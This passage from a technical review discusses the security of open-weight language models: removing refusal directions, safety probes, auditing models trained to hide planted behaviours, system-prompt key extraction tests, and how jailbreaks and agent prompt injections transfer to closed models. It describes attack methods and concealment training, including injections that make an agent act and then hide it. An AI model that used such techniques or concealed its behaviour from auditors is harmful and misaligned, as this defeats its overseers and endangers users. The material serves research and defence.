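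The claim that there is only one such direction has held up less well. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients instead of averages to search models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They found several directions that control refusal independently, and regions in which every direction controls refusal. Reblitz-Richardson found a different complication in GPT-OSS-20B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. That reasoning can lead the model into or out of a refusal.

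Models also refuse for reasons other than safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. Many of these directions were quite different from one another, yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. Removing the safety direction stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, but they still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the non-safety groups. If a model declines a task after this change, a tester should check whether the request was unclear or impossible.

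Together, these experiments support a narrower claim than the title of the 2024 paper. Changing one direction is enough to switch off most safety refusals in many open models, but the internal mechanism for refusing is more complicated than a single direction.

### Detecting harmful requests with probes

A jailbroken model's activations may still represent a request as harmful. *Minionese* (2026) summarises experiments in which Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal but left the harmfulness signal in the activations. If this is common, a defender could detect an attack by reading the activations, even when the model complies.

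The usual tool for this is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations from labelled examples. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total means the request is probably harmful. Since the model computes the activations anyway, a probe adds almost no computation. Providers can build probes for their own hosted models, but outsiders need the weights to get the activations.

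Researchers often score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that in Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, a probe of the full activation beat the best single direction by 0.06 to 0.12 AUROC at detecting refusal. SmolLM2, a small model from another family, showed no such gain.

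In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (October 2026), Wu and Wei measured how much probes improve with larger models and more labelled examples. They trained probes on 20 base models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using between 32 and a million labels. One of their two probe designs reads the last token of the prompt at a single layer and has 3,584 weights on Qwen2.5-7B, while the other reads every token at every layer and has 100,352.

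Wu and Wei built six new datasets because a probe can do well on many public ones by picking up telltale words. The examples come in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label. For example, one request asks about printing passable twenty-pound notes at home, and the other asks about printing stage money at home. For the jailbreak dataset, they placed pairs like this inside 261 wrappers, mostly public jailbreak templates. Both requests in a pair had the same wrapper, so the probe had to judge the request inside.

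They describe their results in terms of the probe's error, which is 1 minus the AUROC. On a task of telling true statements from false ones, the larger probe's error fell from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 on the largest, with a million labels each. For a model with *N* billion parameters, the error was close to

*E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)*

Doubling the size of the model therefore reduces the error by about 14%. With fewer labels the error is higher. For *D* labels, Wu and Wei estimate it as

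*E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × 3,400 ÷ (3,400 + D√N)*

With no labels, this gives an error of 0.5, the same as guessing. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the error is about 0.32 with 1,000 labels and 0.14 with 10,000, and it can't fall much below 0.10 however many labels the tester adds. Larger models need fewer labels. The smallest Qwen model needed 8,200 to get halfway from guessing to its best performance, while the largest needed 240.

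The same pattern held for harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, with different constants for each task and model family. A team can therefore test a few small models to estimate how well a probe will work on the next size up. These estimates were within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases. The smaller probe tends to do better when labels are scarce. On the true-or-false task with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it did better with up to about 9,100 labels.

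A defender can't tell from these figures how many false alarms to expect, because that depends on where they set the threshold and how rare attacks are. Wu and Wei also used base models and existing jailbreak templates. An attacker who has the weights and knows about the probe could use gradients to search for text that fools both the model and the probe, which is a harder test.

### Practising on models with planted behaviour

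A probe needs labelled examples, so its builder has to know what to look for, and auditors often don't. If they examine a model and find nothing wrong, they can't tell whether the model is clean or their methods are poor. One solution is to fine-tune a model to have a known hidden behaviour, then see whether someone else can find it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 such models, all built on Llama 3.3 70B and each with one of 14 behaviours. For example, one flatters the user, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. A third gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic, and treats everyone else normally. These behaviours are for practice, unlike backdoors that an attacker might plant in a model for others to download.

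To plant each behaviour, the team fine-tuned some models on 3,000 conversations that showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and trained others on 40,000 invented documents that described a model with the behaviour. Many of the resulting models admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made the exercise too easy, so the team trained them to conceal it in one of two ways. One method used only examples of good concealment, and the other also penalised confessions. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them gave 56 models.

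An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was correct. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of investigations.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing plain text, without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
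| Continuing a reply that the tester has begun | 51.6% |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the first three rows, a second AI model wrote a varied set of inputs for the model under investigation. Without these inputs, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent rarely used them or used them badly.

The best tools did not use the model's internals, which weakens the case that deeper access brings better audits. Tools that read or changed activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. But they made the agent slightly worse on models that had learned concealment through penalties. Some of these tools also produced a lot of noise. For instance, pushing a model towards honesty often made it report faults it did not have, and the agent wasted time on them.

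Even so, open weights help with the three tools that worked, because each depends on control over the exact text the model reads, including the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. A local tester always has this control, but a hosted service that applies the chat template itself may not offer it. The control mattered for models trained to favour Anthropic staff, which rarely showed this bias in ordinary chat. When the agent had them write the user's side of the conversation, they wrote users who worked at Anthropic, which was a strong clue. The agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

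The agent's success depended heavily on how the team had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, the agent found 51.3% of the behaviours in models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training, but only 22.2% in models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment training. In the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditing tool that does well on one set of planted behaviours may therefore fail on another.

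Haiku 4.5 is no longer a strong model, so a newer investigator would probably do better with the same tools. But behaviour that researchers plant by fine-tuning on a narrow subject may be easier to find than behaviour that develops during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, training data and agent, so others can repeat the test with better investigators. They also made versions based on Qwen 3 14B, which need much less memory than the 70-billion-parameter originals.

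## How is an attack experiment on a local model set up and measured?

An attack, like an audit, is easy to score when the tester has planted what it is meant to find. In the secret-key test, the tester writes a made-up key into the model's system prompt, tells the model to keep it confidential and then tries to extract it. The attack succeeds if the key appears in the model's reply. The key protects nothing, so the experiment is harmless. A simple program can score it because nobody has to judge whether a reply is dangerous.

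Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers in the Machine*, used this test to study how well models keep confidences. People often disagree about what is confidential. For example, a social security number is fine to give to the tax office but not to an online shop. A fixed key avoids the argument. With *s* for the key and *a* for a reply that the attacker can see, the rule is

*leak = s appears in a*

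The team regards the result as a lower bound on how serious the problem is, since a model that can't protect a fixed string is unlikely to protect anything more complicated.

In the simplest version, the model has no tools. For each trial, a program picks one of 2,000 system prompts at random, inserts a random four-digit key, sends an attack and searches the reply for the key. The team used 14 kinds of attack. Some disguise the request by encoding or translating it, some give the model a role to play, and one imitates the control markers that separate the operator's text from the user's. Over 100 trials of each kind, Llama 3.1 8B leaked the key in 14.6% of trials and the 70B version in 22.4%.

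### Setting up the test

An attack experiment needs a question narrow enough to determine its design, such as "Does the 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B leak the key more often than the unquantised copy under these 14 attacks?" rather than "Is this model secure?" To answer the narrower question, the two runs should differ only in quantisation. In *SoK*, a survey of 272 studies, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that an attack success rate depends on the model, the scoring rule, the defence, the sample of prompts and settings such as output length.

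**Model and commit.** The files behind a model's name can change. Ollama constantly updates most of its models, according to the instructions for the secret-key code, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *llm-confidentiality*. The tester should therefore record the commit, which identifies one version of a Hugging Face repository, or the digest, a fingerprint that Ollama calculates from a model's contents. Ollama checks the digests of a model's files when it downloads them, as slides by SonarSource (2025) show, but this check detects damaged downloads, not updates to the model.

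All six models in *Whispers in the Machine* were quantised to 4 bits, so the 14.6% figure applies to a 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B. The original weights may behave differently.

**Template.** Before the first attack, the tester should print the exact text that the model receives. Some templates have no place for a system prompt, and software may then move it into the user's message or drop it. If the key never reaches the model, every attack fails and the model looks secure. The key can also be lost when a long attack exceeds the context limit, the most text a model can take in at once, and the software cuts off the beginning of the conversation. The tester can catch both errors by removing the confidentiality instruction and asking for the key. If the setup works, the model should produce it nearly every time.

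**System prompt.** The wording of the confidentiality instruction affects how well a model keeps the key. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026) reaches this conclusion by comparing a two-sentence instruction with a longer version that lists explicit constraints. Evertz and Chlosta's team reduced this problem by sampling from 2,000 prompts, but all came from 20 handwritten prompts that a language model had varied, so they may share weaknesses.

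**Sampling settings.** At each step the model gives every token a score, *z*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

*p(token) = exp(z ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(z ÷ T) over all tokens*

*T* is the temperature. If one token scores 1 point higher than another, it is 2.7 times as likely at a temperature of 1 and about 22,000 times as likely at 0.1. A low temperature makes runs more repeatable, and the team used 0.01. But an experiment to measure how often a deployed assistant leaks should use that assistant's temperature, because a reply that is rare at 1 may never appear at 0.01.

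**Baselines.** The team asked each model 100 harmless questions, such as whether it likes pineapple on pizza, and neither model leaked the key, so the leaks in the main test were due to the attacks. A second useful baseline is a direct request for the key. In another experiment, where the models worked as agents with email, notes, a calendar and cloud storage, a direct request succeeded 39% of the time against Llama 3.1 70B, and the 14 attacks raised that rate by a factor of only 1.3. Against Gemma 2 27B, they raised a much lower starting rate eightfold. Without this baseline, a tester would have credited the attacks with many leaks that a direct request would also have produced.

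At a temperature near zero, a model mostly gives the same reply each time it receives the same text, so each repetition should change something that the tester doesn't want the result to depend on, such as the key or the system prompt. At higher temperatures, replies vary more, and repeating the same text measures how often the attack succeeds.

Searching a model's replies for the key is an objective way to score an attack, but it misses replies that spell out the digits as words or put spaces between them. It can also miss subtler leaks, so a leak rate measured this way is a minimum. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), for example, attackers recovered numeric secrets from eight hosted models by analysing their replies to unrelated questions.

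The tester also has to decide whether to count trials that break down. In the agent experiments, the team excluded the roughly 10% of trials that ended in errors such as failed tool calls. If 15 of 100 trials leak and 10 break down, the leak rate is 15% with the broken trials and 16.7% without them. Hong and colleagues also note that a low success rate may mean only that the model couldn't follow the disguised request. For example, an attack that encodes its request will fail on a model too weak to decode it.

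### Tools for running the test

Transformers, llama.cpp, Ollama and vLLM run the model. The testing tools garak, PyRIT and Inspect send the prompts and score the replies.

| Tool | What it does in a secret-key test |
|---|---|
| Transformers | Loads the original weights in Python and gives access to activations and gradients |
| llama.cpp | Runs GGUF files on ordinary computers |
| Ollama | Downloads a model with its template and default settings, then runs it |
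| vLLM | Answers many requests at once, which suits thousands of trials |
| garak | Sends ready-made attacks and checks the replies |
| PyRIT | Runs automated attacks, including ones that adapt over several messages |
| Inspect | Provides the parts for building a custom test |

Ollama chooses the template and several settings for its users, which is convenient but can make errors harder to trace, because a strange result could come from the model or from Ollama. In *Bug (model use)*, the form for reporting faulty output, llama.cpp's maintainers ask people who found a problem through a program such as Ollama to reproduce it with llama.cpp's own tools. A security tester who gets a surprising attack success rate can likewise repeat the experiment with those tools.

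The software also changes quickly, so it is worth recording the version of the engine as well as the model. Luu (2026) reports in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* that vLLM's developers merged 1,918 code changes in June 2026, or 64 a day. An engine that handles many requests together may also do its arithmetic in a different order depending on what else is in the batch, and the tiny rounding differences can change a token. vLLM's batch-invariant mode is meant to prevent this, and release notes on SourceForge describe faster support for it.

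NVIDIA's garak is the closest tool to a ready-made version of the secret-key test. Version 0.18.0, current in early December 2026, has more than 190 probes, including a group that tries to extract system prompts, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. The tool runs models from Hugging Face and Ollama as well as GGUF files, and it logs every attempt. The tester would add a detector that searches for the key.

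By default, garak generates five replies to each prompt, so it is important to say whether a success rate is per reply or per prompt. If each reply has a 20% chance of leaking the key and the five replies are independent, the chance that at least one reply to a prompt leaks it is 67%.

PyRIT, from Microsoft's AI Red Team, is a better choice for attacks that develop over a conversation. Microsoft's *PyRIT* page describes a command-line scanner, a graphical interface and a Python framework, all of which work with Hugging Face and Ollama models. Version 1.0.0 came out on 24 July 2026, according to Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*, and PyRIT had reached 1.2.1 by early December.

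The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* suits testers who want to control the whole design of an experiment. In a secret-key test, the dataset would hold the system prompts and attacks, the solver would run the conversation, and the scorer would check for the key. Inspect also comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations. The institute released *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) on 26 September and still classed it as beta software.

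### How many trials are enough?

A measured rate varies by chance even when nothing about the model changes. For a rate *p* from *n* independent trials, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

*p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)*

If testers repeated the whole experiment many times and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For the two Llama models, with 1,400 trials each, the intervals are 14.6% ± 1.8 points and 22.4% ± 2.2 points. These intervals do not overlap, so the larger model's higher rate is unlikely to be due to chance.

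Results for single attacks are much less certain. With 100 trials and a rate of 15%, the interval is ± 7 points, and halving that interval takes four times as many trials. The attack that imitates control markers succeeded 27.3 times as often on the 70B model as on the 8B one. Each model had 100 trials, so the 8B model can have leaked at most three times. The gap is clearly real, but one more leak from the 8B model would have cut the ratio by at least a quarter.

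The formula fails when nothing leaks, because it gives an interval of zero width. In that case, a common rule is to divide 3 by the number of trials to get an upper limit. If 100 harmless questions produce no leaks, the true rate is probably below 3%.

All this assumes that the trials are independent, and they rarely are. Suppose 2 of the 14 attacks always work and the other 12 never do. The overall rate is 14.3% however many trials the tester runs. More trials narrow the interval, but they don't help predict whether a fifteenth attack would work. A report should therefore give the rate for each attack as well as the average.

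### Two 4-bit copies of the same model

Several of the same researchers later used the test to check whether two copies of a model behave alike. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) attacked CodeLlama 7B, an older programming model from Meta, at seven levels of precision. One set of copies came from Ollama and the other from TheBloke, a Hugging Face account that publishes quantised versions of other developers' models.

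The two copies leaked the key about equally often at full precision, but at 4 bits TheBloke's copy leaked it nearly four times as often as Ollama's.

| Copy of CodeLlama 7B | Attack success rate | Probable leaks and trials | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama, 4-bit | 15.49% | 154 of 994 | 13.2% to 17.7% |
| TheBloke, 4-bit | 58.16% | 57 of 98 | 48.4% to 67.9% |
| Ollama, unquantised | 18.21% | 181 of 994 | 15.8% to 20.6% |
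| TheBloke, unquantised | 19.39% | 19 of 98 | 11.6% to 27.2% |

The trial counts are inferred from the percentages. *Chasing Shadows* reports 1,000 trials for every copy, spread over 16 kinds of attack, but a rate of 15.49% is impossible with 1,000 trials, which can only produce multiples of 0.1%. All seven of Ollama's CodeLlama rates fit 994 trials, and all seven of TheBloke's fit 98. The team's code splits the requested number of trials equally between the attacks. With 14 attacks and rounding down, a request for 1,000 trials gives 994 and a request for 100 gives 98. TheBloke's copies were therefore probably tested with about a tenth of the stated trials.

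Having only 98 trials makes the result less precise but doesn't change the main finding. The interval for TheBloke's 4-bit copy is ± 9.8 points, and it would be ± 3.1 with 1,000 trials. The gap between the two 4-bit copies is 42.7 points, give or take 10, so chance can't explain it.

Evertz and colleagues do not identify the cause. Loss of precision may explain the results on Ollama, where the rate was 69.52% at 2 bits, 40.95% at 3 bits and between 14% and 19% from 4 bits upwards. It does not explain the results for TheBloke's copies well, because their rates stayed between 58% and 70% at every level of quantisation, and the 8-bit copy leaked 63.27% of the time. Storing weights in 8 bits usually changes a model very little, so a jump from 19% to 63% suggests that the quantised files shared some other difference from the unquantised one.

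The chat template is one possible cause. If the software wrapped the system prompt in the wrong markers, the model may not have treated the confidentiality instruction as an instruction. The files may also have held different models. CodeLlama comes in a base version and a version that Meta tuned to follow instructions, and the base version is less likely to keep a secret when told to. The two sets may also have run on different software with different defaults. *Chasing Shadows* lists TheBloke as an inference engine, but TheBloke is an uploader, so it is unclear what software ran those files. The appendix doesn't resolve these questions, because its table of models has two entries for Llama 2 7B and none for CodeLlama.

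The results for the other models don't suggest a single cause. TheBloke's 4-bit copy of Llama 2 7B also leaked more often than Ollama's (29.59% against 4.02%), but their 6-bit and 8-bit copies leaked at similar rates. Ollama's 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B leaked 10.04% of the time and its unquantised copy 21.18%, a larger difference than either chance or 8-bit rounding would normally produce.

A follow-up experiment could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. The tester would first compare the text that each copy receives, token by token, then run both 4-bit files in the same version of llama.cpp with the same template and settings. If the gap disappeared, the cause would be in the packaging. If it remained, the tester could quantise Meta's original weights and check which copy the result resembled. Two files described as "4-bit" may also have been quantised by different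 methods, which can round the same weights differently. vLLM alone supports several, including GPTQ, AWQ and the ones in GGUF files.

Whatever the cause, if a paper reported "CodeLlama 7B, 4-bit", readers could not tell whether to expect 15% or 58%. Hosted models have the same problem. Two versions released as GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the key in 4.63% and 16.11% of trials.

### How often do researchers leave out these details?

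*Chasing Shadows* also reviews research from the 2023 and 2024 proceedings of eight leading conferences, four on security and four on software engineering. A keyword search found more than 1,000 candidates, and the team kept the 72 papers that depended on language models and dealt with security. Some tested the security of the models, and others used them for tasks such as finding bugs.

Fifteen researchers checked the papers for nine common mistakes, or "pitfalls". Each paper had two independent readers, who then discussed where they disagreed. Of the 648 decisions, 25 went to a larger group. Agreement was moderate on average, with a score of 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

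Every paper had at least one pitfall in some or all of its work. The most common was failing to identify the model precisely, which was fully present in 53 papers (73.6%) and partly present in another 9. None of those 62 acknowledged it. Reviewers agreed on this pitfall more than on most (score 0.69). About a third of the papers had, or probably had, a problem with inputs too long for the model, and a similar share relied on prompts that were too uniform or too vague. Other pitfalls included generalising from one model to others, testing on data the model might have seen in training, and using automated judges' labels without checking them.

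The 73.6% depends on a strict rule, under which reviewers marked the pitfall as fully present if a paper omitted any one required detail, such as the commit or the quantisation level, for all its models. A paper that named the model and its size but not the commit would count, even if the omission had no effect on its conclusions. The figure measures how often an exact repeat is impossible, and is little evidence of how many results are wrong. It also covers only papers from 2023 and 2024, when fewer people knew about these problems. Still, the CodeLlama result shows that an omitted detail can matter a great deal, and readers can't tell when it does.

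### What to report

Evertz and colleagues recommend stating the exact model, how and when the researchers obtained it, and every setting that affects its output. A complete report of the secret-key test would give the following details.

| Part of the experiment | Details to state |
|---|---|
| Question | The comparison, and the one thing that differs between runs |
| Model | Repository, file name, commit or digest, download date, and any fine-tuning or adapter |
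| Quantisation | Number of bits, method, and who made the copy |
| Software | Name and version of the engine and testing tool, and the hardware |
| Input | Chat template, all system prompts, context limit, and one full example of the text the model received |
| Sampling | Temperature, other sampling settings, maximum reply length and random seed |
| Attacks | Source and version of each attack, and the number of messages or attempts it may use |
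| Baselines | Results for harmless questions and for a direct request |
| Scoring | The exact rule for a leak, and whether the rate is per reply or per prompt |
| Results | Leaks and trials for each attack, broken trials, and confidence intervals |

Raw counts take up almost no space and let readers check the arithmetic. The code and full replies are also worth publishing, so that other researchers can apply a different scoring rule without rerunning the model.

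## Do results from open models hold for closed ones?

If two 4-bit copies of CodeLlama can leak a secret at very different rates, a result from one model may be a poor guide to another. Yet testers who care about a closed model often experiment on an open one, because it costs less and gives them gradients to search with. The open model is then a surrogate, which they attack in place of the real target. An attack transfers if it works on the target without any changes:

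*transfer rate from A to B = attacks that work on both A and B ÷ attacks that work on A*

If 40 attacks get an open model to name the murderer and 10 of them also work on the bookshop's hosted model, the transfer rate is 25%.

In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how well attacks transfer between six models acting as web agents. Each agent did a routine task, such as checking a calendar, on a copy of a popular website. The team had planted text on the site urging the agent to click a button or link, and the attack succeeded if the agent clicked. Every model faced the same 630 combinations of task and text. The table shows some of the results, with the source of the attacks on the left and the target along the top. GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick are open-weight models.

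| Attacks that worked on | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | – | 90.0% | 88.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 56.7% | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.0% | 52.0% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.0% | 39.2% | – |
| All 630 attacks | 13% | 20% | 43% |

Attacks that worked on GPT-5 transferred to the five possible targets 82.5% of the time on average, while attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1 transferred only 39.1% of the time. Korgul and colleagues conclude that the attacks that break the strongest model are roughly a subset of those that break weaker ones.

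Much of this asymmetry arises because far more attacks worked on DeepSeek-R1 than on GPT-5. Of the 630 attacks, 273 worked on DeepSeek-R1 and 80 on GPT-5, and the percentages imply that 71 worked on both. Those 71 are 88.8% of GPT-5's total but 26.0% of DeepSeek-R1's. A fairer measure compares each transfer rate with the target model's overall success rate, shown in the bottom row. An attack that worked on DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely as the average attack to work on GPT-5, and the same was true in the other direction.

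Only 9 of the 357 attacks that failed on DeepSeek-R1 worked on GPT-5. A tester who tried only DeepSeek-R1's 273 successful attacks on GPT-5 would have found 71 of the 80 that worked there, with fewer than half the runs needed to try them all. But the overlap between the two models may be due more to the web pages than to the wording of the attacks. Each task used either a button or a link, and 77 of the 80 successes on GPT-5 involved a button.

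### Why attacks transfer, and why they fail to

Developers train their models on much of the same public text and use similar methods to teach them to follow instructions and refuse requests, so the models can end up with similar weaknesses. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), which used models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, attributes the transfer of jailbreaks between models to similarities in how the models represent their input. The type of attack probably affects transfer too. Asking for a page from the murderer's diary relies on an idea that any capable model can understand, while a meaningless string from a gradient search is fitted to one model's weights.

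Closed models are usually much larger than a surrogate and may differ in their safety training. Many hosted services also have filters around the model, while a local surrogate has none. Together, these differences can have a large effect. In Fasano and colleagues' tests, the simple techniques that usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards never worked on Claude models. An outsider usually can't tell whether the model or a filter stopped an attack.

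Even models with the same training data and safety training can have different weaknesses. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, started with existing base models of 1 billion parameters, three for each of 25 mixtures of training data. The three models for each mixture differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights and the order of the data. Chang's team gave two copies of each model the same safety training, in different orders, which produced 150 models. The team collected 20 replies from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and measured how similar the models were in which prompts they refused.

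| What differed between two models | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the order of the later training | 0.984 |
| Also the random seed of the base model | 0.811 |
| Also the training data of the base model | 0.779 |

Changing the seed made much more difference than additionally changing the data. It also often changed which attack was most effective. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one was most effective on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a base model, but in only 27% of pairs whose base models had different seeds.

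The strongest prompts still transferred well. Chang and colleagues found that the tenth of prompts that most often got past one model's refusals worked only about 7% less often on a model with a different seed. Tests on a surrogate might therefore identify a dangerous group of attacks without showing which one is most dangerous for the target. These models are tiny, and larger ones may behave differently.

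### Conflicting evidence since 2023

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) introduced GCG, a gradient-guided search for jailbreak suffixes, and reported that suffixes found on open models also worked on closed ones. The idea that open models can stand in for closed ones owes much to this paper.

GCG did much worse in a recent comparison. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, used several methods to find jailbreaks on Qwen3-8B, then tried those jailbreaks on two closed models. GCG succeeded on 2.0% of requests to OpenAI's o4-mini and 2.7% of requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their own method succeeded on 64.0% and 71.3%. This method trains a small program to choose how another language model should reword the prompt, and rewards rewordings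 that draw Qwen's attention away from the harmful words in the request.

These percentages combine how often a method worked on Qwen3-8B with how often its successes transferred. They are all consistent with a denominator of 150 requests, including those where the method had already failed on Qwen. The table shows the two rates separately, assuming the team replayed only its successes, as it says it did.

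| Method | Successes on Qwen3-8B | Also on o4-mini | Also on Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 32 | 3 (9%) | 4 (13%) |
| PAIR | 48 | 28 (58%) | 41 (85%) |
| The team's method | 144 | 96 (67%) | 107 (74%) |

GCG's attacks still transfer badly, but attacks from PAIR, an older method that needs only text access, transfer about as well as the new method's. The new method's main advantage is that it finds three times as many attacks on the surrogate model.

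*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports very different results from a large competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants hid instructions in material that an agent would read, such as an email or a code file. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and usually also give no sign of the attack in its final reply to the user.

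The organisers selected 2,679 successful attacks and reran them on every model. None of the attacks that first succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, a large open-weight model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On more vulnerable models, the same attacks worked 25% to 64% of the time. Only 44 of the selected attacks first succeeded against Opus 4.5, but they worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

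As in the web-agent test, this asymmetry is partly because weak models are vulnerable to many attacks, whatever their source. That can't be the full explanation, because 2.5% of all the selected attacks worked on Opus 4.5, and a smaller share of Qwen's did. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on weak models often use simple tricks, while an attack that gets past strong safety training exploits a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. Participants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another, which may have raised the transfer rates.

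Two other teams each tested a single set of attacks on several closed models. In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) invented conversations that led up to a harmful request, and used an automated search to make them more effective against gpt-oss-120B. They then sent 40 of the most successful, unchanged, to five closed models. In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used gradients to optimise attacks on Qwen2.5-14B, then converted the results into ordinary text before trying them on other models.

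| Study | Surrogate | Closed target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Qwen3 VL 235B | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% |
| | | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% |
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | o4-mini | 64.0% |
| | | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.3% |
| Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues | gpt-oss-120B | GPT-4o mini | 90% |
| | | GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash | 70% each |
| | | Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% |
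| | | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15% |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.2% |
| | | GPT-4.1 | 29.5% |
| | | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.8% |

### Why the rates differ so much

The success rate depends a lot on the target model. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues used the same 40 attacks and the same judge on every target, and the success rate ranged from 15% to 90%. Two studies each took attacks from one surrogate and ran them on both Claude and other companies' models. The Claude models had the lowest success rates in both studies. Lin and colleagues did not test a Claude model, so their 71.3% does not contradict the competition's 0%.

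The rule for success matters almost as much. Rodríguez Béjar's team had a language model score each reply from 0 to 5 and counted a 4, meaning nearly complete harmful instructions, as a success. If only a 5 counts, the success rate on GPT-5 falls from 70% to 17.5%. The stricter rule is also more consistent, since the team chose these 40 attacks because they had scored 5 on gpt-oss-120B. That model was also the judge. A search that uses a judge's scores to improve its attacks will tend to keep some attacks whose replies the judge overrates. Lin's team used GPT-4 as its judge and checked it against people, who agreed with it on 96 of 100 replies.

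A jailbreak that gets a harmful answer is a different test from a prompt injection that makes an agent act and then hide what it did. Comparing their success rates directly would confuse the difference in task difficulty with the effect of changing models.

The number of attempts can also change the result. Many attacks in the competition failed when the organisers reran them on the model they came from. If an attack works half the time on its source model, one failed attempt on another model is weak evidence that it doesn't transfer. A fair comparison would run each attack several times on both models.

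Some very high success rates come from attacks that do more than replay a fixed prompt. *MJ* (2026) trained one language model to attack GPT-OSS-20B over several turns of conversation. Without further training, that attacker succeeded about 98% of the time against both GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The attacker's skill transferred, since it could write new messages for each target. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) instead transferred choices about which attack methods to use. Choices learned on small models worked well on larger models in the same family and sometimes on another company's models. Both results are relevant to defenders, but neither shows that a saved list of prompts will keep working.

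### Comparing with no attack

A success rate on the target can also mislead if the target would have answered the plain request anyway. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, optimised a single image on Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model that accepts images, and sent it to other models along with harmful requests. They also sent the requests without an attack.

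| Closed target | No attack | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26% | 39% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 24% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 20% |

On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attack succeeded 20% of the time, but plain requests succeeded 30% of the time, so the 20% isn't evidence that the attack transfers. The attack probably didn't make the model safer either. The rates fit a test with 50 requests, which would mean 10 successes with the attack and 15 without it, a difference small enough to be chance. On GPT-5, the same number of requests would mean the image gained one extra success.

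The gains on the first three models are larger, but still smaller than the attack's success rates suggest. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the attack succeeded 42% of the time, but plain requests succeeded 28% of the time, so the gain is 14 points. The team left out the most harmful requests for these three models, which may help explain why plain requests succeeded so often.

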